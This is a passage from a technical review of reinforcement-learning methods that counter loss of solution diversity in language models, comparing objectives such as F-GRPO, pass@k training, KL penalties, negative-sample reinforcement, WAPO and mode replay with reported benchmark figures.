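When answers are long and nobody can list the valid ones, a program can use the model's own probabilities instead of frequencies. He, Fried and Welleck proposed one such method in 2025, the unlikeliness reward. According to Plyusov and colleagues, it gives more weight to rare correct responses to counter GRPO's bias toward responses that already rank high in probability. It therefore acts within the set of correct responses, as UCPO does.

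Differential smoothing, which Gai and colleagues also proposed in 2025, adjusts the reward using the log-probability of the whole response. It treats correct and incorrect responses differently, because a bonus for every unlikely response would also reward unlikely mistakes. Lochab and colleagues note that Gai and colleagues analyse training with a KL penalty, where they find that selection and reinforcement enlarge the base model's imbalance among correct answers. Neither remedy needs a program that recognises solution modes, but both rely on response probabilities, which don't distinguish a new method from an old one written in unusual words.

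### Objectives that see only the success rate

Another group of remedies starts from the measure on which trained models do badly. If pass@k is the goal, training can aim at it directly. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, give the gradient for one prompt. Since pass@k is 1 − (1 − P)^k, it is

k(1 − P)^(k − 1) × ∇P

The factor in front is k times the probability that k − 1 other attempts all fail. A correct response matters only if the other attempts all fail.

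This gradient always points in the same direction as ∇P. The same is true of any objective that depends on the policy only through P, because the gradient of F(P) is F′(P) × ∇P. Thrampoulidis and colleagues use this rule to work out what existing methods implicitly maximise. For large groups and without clipping, GRPO maximises 2 arcsin(√P). MaxRL's advantages give ∇P/P, the gradient of log P. For a finite group size G, its average update is the sum of the pass@k gradients for k from 1 to G − 1, each divided by k.

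F-GRPO, by Plyusov and colleagues, multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − m)^γ, where m is the fraction of correct responses and γ is 0.5 or 1. They borrowed the idea from focal loss, which gives less weight to examples a classifier already gets right. With γ = 1, F-GRPO halves all advantages in the group of eight, for both method a and method b.

For a single prompt, these methods differ only in the number that multiplies ∇P. The table gives it for large groups:

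| P | Dr. GRPO | GRPO | F-GRPO, γ = 1 | Pass@8 | MaxRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 0.33 | 0.0000008 | 1.1 |

With independent logits, all five methods therefore follow the same average path, as GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL did earlier. The five methods differ only in how far a prompt moves along that path. Pass@8 training almost stops once half the responses are correct, so it leaves some variety intact by giving up further accuracy. GRPO speeds up again near P = 1, where F-GRPO slows down.

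Thrampoulidis and colleagues interpret the factor 1 − m as a regulariser that encourages the policy to explore other solutions by keeping some probability on wrong responses. For γ = 1, the implied objective is arcsin(√P) + √(P(1 − P)), and the second term fits this interpretation because it is largest at P = 0.5. But the sum increases up to P = 1, so the regulariser delays the last gains without changing the optimum. It also does not specify how probability should be divided among correct responses.

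These methods can still raise average pass@k over a benchmark by shifting training effort to problems where P is low. In Plyusov and colleagues' tests with groups of eight, F-GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's average pass@256 in mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3%, and pass@1 from 37.3% to 38.6%. Correct solutions that had been improbable under the original model also lost less probability: their negative log-likelihood rose by 0.46 on average, compared with 0.68 without F-GRPO. Across three models and three training methods, adding the weights raised pass@256 in mathematics by an average of 3.5 points.

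A KL penalty gave an even higher pass@256 (72.0%) but a lower pass@1 (37.2%). Plyusov and colleagues also chose γ by average pass@1 in mathematics at the best checkpoint, which slightly favours their method.

The comparison by Lochab and colleagues comes closest to testing whether such gains involve more varied solutions. Pass@k training and F-GRPO both raised pass@64 for all three models, but the fraction of new equations rose only from 0.182 to 0.187 with Pass@k training and to 0.184 with F-GRPO. UCPO, which unlike the other two distinguishes between correct responses, reached 0.215. The theory predicts this pattern. Pass@k training also lowered pass@1 by 5 to 7 points, as expected of a method that stops early on easy prompts.

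MaxRL fits the pattern too, since in d'Aliberti and colleagues' runs it protected pass@32 but not the variety of correct solutions.

Equal paths on one prompt don't guarantee equal results in a network, because changing one prompt's weight changes its effect on the others. If easy problems teach the model to use one method everywhere, giving them less weight could preserve variety on harder ones. The small differences in equations suggest this effect was minor in those runs.

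### Matching a distribution

Distribution-matching methods set each outcome's final share of probability in advance and train the policy toward it. Generative flow networks, an older family of such methods, learn to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards by balancing the probability that flows into and out of each partial solution. FlowRL applies this idea to language models. Sinha and colleagues point out that such methods usually need extra components, such as a learned normalising constant, and present their own scaling as a way to reach a reward-proportional distribution without them.

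In tests by the developers of a competing method, FlowRL did no better than GRPO on the two-dimensional grid, where both settled on a single region, and did worse than GRPO on two of the three HypoSpace tasks. If FlowRL's target gives equal weight to equal rewards, training must have fallen short of that target, which can happen in a limited run. FlowRL might do better with settings tuned for it.

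According to Lochab and colleagues, LAD (Wendi Li and Sharon Li, 2026) replaces the expected advantage with a divergence that preserves the previous policy's proportions among correct responses. If one correct response is three times as common as another, it should stay three times as common while both become more common relative to wrong ones. The replicator equation has the same property.

This would remove the systematic feedback, but it wouldn't reverse changes caused by chance. If a lucky group moves the ratio from 3 to 3.5, the next update tends to preserve 3.5 rather than restore 3. Over many updates the ratio can wander, as in genetic drift. A penalty tied to a fixed reference model pulls the ratio back, and an even target pulls it toward 1.

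### Should every accepted solution survive?

The main objection to equal or reward-proportional shares is that some answers should disappear. A reward-proportional policy does badly when there are many mediocre answers. Suppose one answer earns 1 and a thousand others earn 0.1 each. The rewards add up to 101, so the best answer gets a probability of about 1%, whereas maximising expected reward would give it nearly all the probability.

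A designer can fix this example by training on the fourth power of each reward, which gives the best answer 91%. But the right power depends on how many mediocre answers exist, which nobody knows for a language model.

Right/wrong rewards avoid the problem only if the checking program is reliable. Suppose a programming task has three sound solutions and seven flawed ones that happen to pass the tests. If the model divides its responses evenly among all ten, 70% of them are flawed. Ordinary training could also end up on a flawed solution, but if a sound one is the most common at the start, the feedback favors it. Frequency scaling instead favors rare solutions. A flawed program that appears once in a group of 16 receives a reward of 16, while each of eight copies of a sound program receives 2.

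Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that more diversity can preserve undesirable or low-quality solutions if the reward doesn't penalise them enough. They reply that the reward has to capture what matters, for example by including toxicity filters for molecules or factual accuracy checks for text. Anschel and colleagues say that their reward relies on the answers being equally valid and is hard to extend to tasks that require a trade-off between accuracy and variety.

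UCPO can be partly defended because it never rewards a response that the checker rejects, and τ limits how much it favours rare ones. Its literal target, equal probability for every accepted response, is harder to defend. Adding an irrelevant sentence usually leaves a correct response correct, so the number of accepted responses grows enormously with length, and a policy that met the target would almost always write close to the maximum length. Equal probability makes sense only across solution modes that someone has defined, and UCPO's weights don't use any.

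Preserving proportions is safer when the original model already produces mostly sound solutions, because a rare exploit then stays rare relative to them. It helps little when the original model hardly ever uses a good alternative.

The objection is weakest for tasks like HypoSpace, where a program checks the whole answer and accepts any valid one. It applies most to mathematics when only the final answer is checked, because a correct response may be rare because its reasoning contains errors that happened to cancel. UCPO produces a larger share of new equations, but this measure doesn't separate new methods from such accidents.

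## Remedies that limit, filter or replay updates

Developers can also change the updates instead of the reward. They can limit the updates that reduce variety fastest, train on only some of the responses, or keep training on solutions that the model has stopped producing.

### Entropy bonuses and covariance clipping

The usual entropy bonus adds the average entropy of the next token, multiplied by a small coefficient, to the objective. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an adaptive version that adjusts the coefficient to keep entropy above a chosen threshold. When d'Aliberti and colleagues tuned Dr. GRPO for accuracy on each ModeBench task, a coefficient of 0.001 gave the best pass@8 on Countdown (0.635, up from 0.493) and on MathIR (0.490, up from 0.460). However, they ran only two seeds per setting.

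Cui and colleagues, who derived the covariance law for entropy, proposed two methods that act on far fewer tokens. Both give each token in a batch the score

(log π − mean log π) × (A − mean A)

where the means run over the batch. The average score is the covariance between log-probability and advantage, and entropy tends to fall when it is positive. According to *ENVS* (2026), Cui and colleagues found it positive throughout training with four algorithms, including GRPO and RLOO. This isn't inevitable. As *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) explains, entropy rises when the unlikely responses are the ones that earn the reward.

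Clip-Cov randomly selects high-scoring tokens and leaves them out of the update. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the original work's settings, which select 0.02% of all tokens from those scoring between 1 and 5. KL-Cov takes the highest-scoring tokens and penalises movement away from the policy that sampled them. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) applies this penalty to the top 0.02% of tokens, with a coefficient of 1.

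A token can get a high Clip-Cov score by being likely and in a good response, or by being unlikely and in a bad one. The first is harder because a log-probability can't exceed 0. If the average log-probability is −0.37, a typical value before training, a token with probability 1 needs an advantage 2.7 above the mean to score 1. A token with probability 0.01 needs an advantage only 0.24 below the mean to reach the same score. Clip-Cov therefore works mostly by removing the penalty on unlikely tokens in wrong responses.

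The *Recipe* page of verl, an open training library, reports that Clip-Cov and KL-Cov improve on GRPO's average maths benchmark scores by 2.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. A later comparison, *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), found no stable ranking. Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy at 3 billion parameters and KL-Cov at 7 billion, but a third method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training and still solved 71% of MATH500 at 7 billion. The 7-billion-parameter Clip-Cov run fell from 60.8% to 0.2% on MATH500 within 400 steps, as its responses grew to the length limit. By then almost every response was wrong, so most groups produced no update and Clip-Cov had little to clip. The run logs in *What Broke & Why* (2026) also support the view that Clip-Cov slows collapse but doesn't always prevent it.

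### Uncertain tokens, one solution

Even a method that kept entropy constant might not preserve several solutions. The entropy of a model's correct responses is the entropy of the solution modes plus the average entropy of the wording within each mode. Suppose a model always solves the arithmetic puzzle with the sum 3 + 6 + 9 and uses its six orders equally often. Its entropy is log 6, or 1.79, although it uses only one method. A model that uses both methods equally often, each written in one fixed way, has an entropy of 0.69. An entropy bonus would reward the first model more. Maximizing entropy over the seven correct expressions would make them equally likely and give the sum a share of 6/7.

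*What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) proves a similar result for single tokens. If the vocabulary is divided into two classes, the change in entropy splits exactly into changes within each class and a change in how often the model samples from each class. Total entropy can therefore hold steady while one part rises and another falls.

Wan, Shen and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *DSDR*, saying that token-level bonuses add local randomness without producing distinct lines of reasoning. Their method first gives correct responses a small bonus for differing from the rest of the group, measured by text similarity and by formulas that no other response contains. It then applies a token-entropy bonus to correct responses only, with most of the weight on the most distinctive ones. They report consistent gains in accuracy and pass@k. GRPO's division by the standard deviation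 magnifies the first bonus in groups where every response is correct.

### KL penalties in practice

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model over whole responses, including the solutions they contain. Li et al. replace the usual reverse KL with other f-divergences, a family of measures based on the ratio of two distributions' probabilities. The family includes the forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of the two distributions with their average.

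The choice of divergence affects what happens to a solution that the policy has nearly lost. The forward KL can be estimated from responses sampled from the reference model, and minimising it raises their probability under the policy. These samples still include the nearly lost solution as often as the reference model produces it. The forward KL also grows without limit as the solution's probability under the policy approaches zero, whereas the Jensen–Shannon divergence is bounded and so penalises the loss less strongly.

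Li et al. attribute diversity collapse to sequential learning in neural networks and say that reinforcement learning with a separate entry for each case avoids it in principle. This is true of the success rate on each problem, since exact gradients never lower it when logits are independent. But the shares of different correct solutions can still collapse, because the feedback between equally good responses occurs even without a neural network.

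D'Aliberti and colleagues tested how much a penalty helps by training Qwen2.5-0.5B with Dr. GRPO and six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3. Averaged over the three tasks where they could measure the initial model's diversity, a stronger penalty preserved more diversity but lowered pass@8. The penalty limits how far training can raise accuracy. At β = 0.3, the optimum of the penalised objective multiplies the odds of a correct answer by at most 28, so a model that starts out right 1% of the time can't get beyond 22%.

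How well the penalty worked depended heavily on the task, because a penalty can only preserve variety that the reference model already has. On PantryPlan, where the initial model had a pairwise diversity of 0.91, the strongest penalty gave a diversity of 0.93 and a pass@8 of 0.825, both higher than with the researchers' own method. The penalty also did better than their method in Python. On MathIR, the same β reduced pass@8 to 0.207, compared with 0.816 for their method, and diversity was still only 0.10.

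### Training only on wrong responses

GRPO raises the probability of right responses and lowers that of wrong ones. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested each half alone. Positive sample reinforcement (PSR) rewards right responses with +1 and ignores wrong ones. Negative sample reinforcement (NSR) penalises wrong responses with −1 and ignores right ones. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 maths problems, with eight responses per problem.

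NSR improved on the base model at every number of attempts up to 256. Its pass@1 was close to that of GRPO and PPO, although it never reinforced a correct response. PSR raised the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 but did worse than the base model with more than eight attempts. Entropy on test questions dropped quickly under PSR, more slowly under GRPO, and hardly at all under NSR. With Qwen3-4B, NSR reached a pass@1 of 94.0% and a pass@64 of 98.0% on the MATH test set, compared with 93.9% and 98.2% for GRPO, while PSR made the model worse.

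Zhu and colleagues explain the difference through the token gradient. A penalty lowers the sampled token's logit and raises all the others in proportion to their probabilities, so the probability taken from a mistake goes mostly to alternatives that were already likely. A reward raises the sampled token's logit and lowers those of all the alternatives, including correct ones.

This account can't be complete, because maximising the success rate P, as PSR does, is the same as minimising the failure rate 1 − P, as NSR does. The two objectives have identical gradients, both in a network and with independent logits, so their average updates agree as long as training uses each sample once and doesn't reweight samples by length. NSR's redistribution also isn't neutral, because raising logits in proportion to probability widens the lead of the more common correct response.

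PSR and NSR differ in how noisy their updates are. In the group of eight with three copies of method a, one of method b and four wrong answers, PSR and NSR each raise the log ratio of a to b by 0.1 at a step size of 0.1, which together make up GRPO's 0.2. Suppose chance had instead produced four a's and no b. PSR would raise the log ratio by 0.3, but NSR would still raise it by 0.1, because its update does not depend on which correct responses the group contains. NSR therefore removes the sampling luck that can give one method an early lead, but not the feedback that enlarges an existing lead.

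The contrast is greatest on solved problems. If all eight responses are right and the two methods are equally common, NSR and GRPO make no update. PSR has no baseline, so it still changes the log ratio by about 0.28 in a random direction each time the problem comes up, much like genetic drift. Zhu and colleagues found that PSR had the largest proportion of fully solved prompts in its batches, so it made many such updates. They split each batch of 1,024 prompts into updates of 256, and reusing samples this way probably adds to the difference.

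They recommend keeping both rewards and penalties but giving the penalties more weight, and report better pass@k overall than with GRPO or PPO. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *AGPO*, agree that penalties should dominate but warn against using them alone. Ruling out mistakes helps only if the model already finds a correct answer plausible, and training without rewards can become unstable and slow to improve pass@1. Their method adds a fixed penalty of −1 to the usual group-relative advantage of every wrong response, so the model also learns from groups in which every response is wrong.

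### Training only on above-average responses

YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) recommend the opposite in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*. Their method, WAPO, computes advantages within the group as usual, then sets the negative advantages to zero. Wrong responses still lower the group's mean reward, so they affect how strongly training reinforces the right ones.

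The argument starts from a surprising property of the softmax. When training changes the logits after drawing token s with advantage A, the probability of any other token i changes by approximately

η A p_i (C − p_s − p_i), with C = Σ p²

The puzzle's opening tokens "3", "6" and "9" have probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so C is 0.51. Rewarding "9" also makes "6" more likely, because C is greater than their combined probability of 0.335. The update lowers the logit of "3" so much that both unlikely tokens gain probability. YSS and colleagues call a sampled token a peak if its probability is at least C and a valley otherwise. Rewarding a peak or penalising a valley usually lowers entropy, and the other two combinations raise it.

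They trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on one kind of update at a time:

| Tokens used | Effect on entropy | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewarded peaks | Falls | Stable, but stops improving early |
| Rewarded valleys | Rises | Collapses into random text |
| Penalised peaks | Rises | Collapses into random text |
| Penalised valleys | Falls | Improves at first, then collapses into confident repetition |

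When all the penalised tokens were used, the model learned quickly at first but later collapsed. Using all the rewarded tokens kept training stable and worked about as well as DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO. In another DAPO run, stricter clipping of penalised tokens raised entropy but ended in collapse, so preserving entropy does not by itself ensure stable training.

WAPO matched or beat GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO, across three small models and four sets of maths and question-answering tasks. Its gains were clearest where the other methods collapsed, and it only matched them where they stayed stable.

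Both teams report improvements, one from discarding the penalties and the other from discarding the rewards. Part of the explanation is that WAPO differs from PSR. With right/wrong rewards and no division by the standard deviation, WAPO gives a correct response an advantage of 1 − m, where m is the fraction of responses in the group that are correct. This advantage shrinks to zero when every response is correct, which stops the drift. YSS and colleagues compared the two methods directly and found that WAPO did better, which they attribute to PSR's lack of importance ratios.

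The two groups also worried about different failures. Zhu and colleagues focused on pass@k at large k, where NSR's low noise helps. YSS and colleagues wanted runs that reuse old samples to keep working for hundreds of steps, which repeated penalties can prevent. In their own experiment with penalised tokens, they found that penalties can help a model early in training and harm it later.

Neither study measured the shares of different correct solutions, so the results give little evidence about the variety of those solutions. For large groups, WAPO's average update on a prompt is (1 − P)∇P, half the gradient of pass@2, so it follows the same average path as GRPO and NSR when logits are independent.

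### Mode replay

All these methods, apart from a penalty toward a reference model, depend on what the current policy samples. Mode replay, from d'Aliberti and colleagues, removes that dependence by storing solutions:

1. When a response reaches a solution mode for the first time on a training prompt, the program stores that response. Each prompt's buffer holds up to 16 modes, with one example of each.
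2. Training makes its ordinary update on fresh samples.
3. In the same step, the program picks one prompt with a nonempty buffer, in rotation, and raises the log-probability of all its stored examples with equal weight.

The method is called Re:Dr when added to Dr. GRPO and Re:Max when added to MaxRL. The stored examples never enter the group, so they don't change the advantages of the responses in it. The method trains the model as much on a solution it found once as on one it found a thousand times.

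With one logit per mode and k stored modes, replay moves the logit of stored mode b at the rate

λ(1/k − π_b)

where λ is the strength of replay. As π_b approaches zero, the ordinary update on b vanishes, but this push approaches λ/k. If ordinary training moves the logits along the gradient of P, the log ratio of two stored modes changes at the rate (1 − P − λ)(π_a − π_b). Replay therefore begins to close the gap once the error rate falls below λ, like an entropy bonus of the same strength. Unlike the bonus, it supports no wrong answers, so its optimum is a policy that is always right and divides its probability equally among the stored modes. Correct modes outside the buffer get nothing.

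D'Aliberti and colleagues prove that no stored mode's probability can fall to zero. The combined update descends the gradient of a single quantity, which is λ times the replay loss, minus a bounded function of P. This quantity never increases, so the replay loss stays bounded, whereas it would be infinite if any stored mode's probability reached zero. The theorem assumes independent logits, exact average updates, constant λ and a buffer that no longer changes. Real buffers keep growing during training, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model will find anything new to store.

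The minimum guaranteed by the proof is also tiny, about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for two stored modes that start at 0.1 each with λ = 0.1. The steady push toward equal shares is a better reason than this bound to expect replay to work.

Across the five ModeBench tasks, Qwen2.5-0.5B averaged a pairwise diversity of 0.376 with Re:Dr, compared with 0.004 with Dr. GRPO alone. A diversity of 0.376 is equivalent to 1.6 equally common solutions. Average pass@8 was 0.748 with Re:Dr and 0.444 with Dr. GRPO alone. Replay increased training time by only 2.4%, and giving Dr. GRPO 50% more samples didn't close the gap.

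Two ablations separate the causes. The first kept only one stored example per prompt:

| Training | Pairwise diversity | pass@8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.004 | 0.444 |
| With one stored example per prompt | 0.218 | 0.707 |
| With one example per mode (Re:Dr) | 0.372 | 0.796 |

The paper gives Re:Dr's pass@8 as 0.796 here and 0.748 elsewhere, without explaining the difference. Storing a single success per prompt accounts for most of the gain in accuracy and more than half of the gain in diversity. One example can't balance two solutions to the same prompt, so the diversity gain probably arises because the stored examples differ between prompts, which keeps the network from learning the same kind of solution for all of them. The second ablation trained on stored modes in proportion to how often fresh samples reached them. Equal weights gave 0.32 more distinct solutions in eight responses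 than this weighting did, with no clear difference in pass@8.

Replay increased diversity least in the largest of the three main models. It added 0.29 to Dr. GRPO's diversity in Qwen2.5-0.5B, 0.27 in Falcon3-1B and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B. In single runs of Qwen2.5-7B on MathIR, MaxRL's pass@8 collapsed to zero. Re:Max prevented this collapse and finished with a pass@8 of 0.744, but nearly all its correct answers to a question used the same solution.

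### Replay against other remedies

D'Aliberti and colleagues also compared replay with other methods on the easiest level of ModeBench, using Qwen2.5-0.5B and five seeds. They tested UCPO, GAPO, MaxRL and three other methods. SetPO rewards a response for what it adds to the variety of meanings in its group. Semantic-MaxEnt gives a correct response a bonus if its mode has been rare so far. RLEP replays past successes without balancing them by mode.

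Re:Max raised average pairwise diversity by 0.320 over Dr. GRPO, GAPO by 0.225 and SetPO by 0.066. None of the other methods compared gained more than about 0.02. GAPO's gains came mainly from PantryPlan (0.653) and Countdown (0.340), and on PantryPlan it beat replay. SetPO's diversity gains came mostly from PantryPlan (0.266), but it also raised Python's pass@8 from 0.338 to 0.834.

RLEP did badly partly because its fixed store of past successes contained hardly more than one mode per prompt. The researchers therefore ran a version that collected successes during training, as replay does. The table gives pairwise diversity:

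| Task | Dr. GRPO | RLEP, collecting during training | Re:Dr |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graph colouring | 0.003 | 0.344 | 0.711 |
| Countdown | 0.017 | 0.054 | 0.538 |
| Python | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.111 |
| MathIR | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| PantryPlan | 0.000 | 0.254 | 0.484 |

This version recovered about a third of Re:Dr's gain. The remaining gap doesn't come from balancing alone, because this version still favoured common successes and also weakened replay as the model solved more prompts.

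The comparison favours replay in several ways. The researchers designed both the benchmark and the winning method, and they didn't tune the other methods for these tasks. Replay, GAPO and Semantic-MaxEnt use the benchmark's definition of a solution mode during training, but UCPO and RLEP don't. UCPO was built for long mathematical reasoning, whereas a PantryPlan answer is six digits. Dr. GRPO had nearly stopped learning in these runs because few groups contained both right and wrong answers, so any method with an extra source of updates had an advantage.

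Even when Dr. GRPO used its most accurate settings, Re:Dr's diversity was higher by 0.71 on graph colouring and 0.47 on PantryPlan, the two tasks with a reported comparison. The Python result is weaker, because Re:Dr's gain in distinct solutions on the second level fell from 0.43 to 0.08 when the researchers counted a divisor and its partner (such as 2 and 9 for 18) as the same choice.

Evidence from outside the benchmark is limited. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on eight human-written programming problems, replay raised the fraction of correct responses during training by 1.4 percentage points. Open-ended work would first require a reliable rule for telling solutions apart.

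### Changing how the model samples

A user who can't retrain a model can raise the sampling temperature, the number each logit is divided by before sampling. If one token is 999 times as likely as the only alternative, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowers the ratio to about 100, and the alternative's probability rises from 0.1% to 1%. The same change applies at every step, so if a 200-token response works only when the model picks the likely token each time, its chance of working falls from 82% to 14%. Raising the temperature is therefore a poor way to recover a rare solution from a model that writes long responses.

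The measured effects of raising the temperature vary widely among the leading models. With explicit reasoning off, raising it from 0 to 2 lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy per response by 6 points but increased its pass@8 from 66% to 79%. For Grok 4.3, going from 1 to 1.5 lowered accuracy by 2.3 points and added 0.05 distinct solutions in eight responses, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The same change ruined Kimi K3's accuracy. For the small models trained with Dr. GRPO, no temperature recovered the lost diversity.

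Mixing models avoids this loss of accuracy, since each model can keep its normal settings. All 21 pairs of leading models gave more distinct solutions than their two members did on average, but only 10 pairs gave more than drawing all eight responses from the more varied member. Mixing also requires paying for and maintaining access to two systems, and the user still needs a way to recognise which answers are right.
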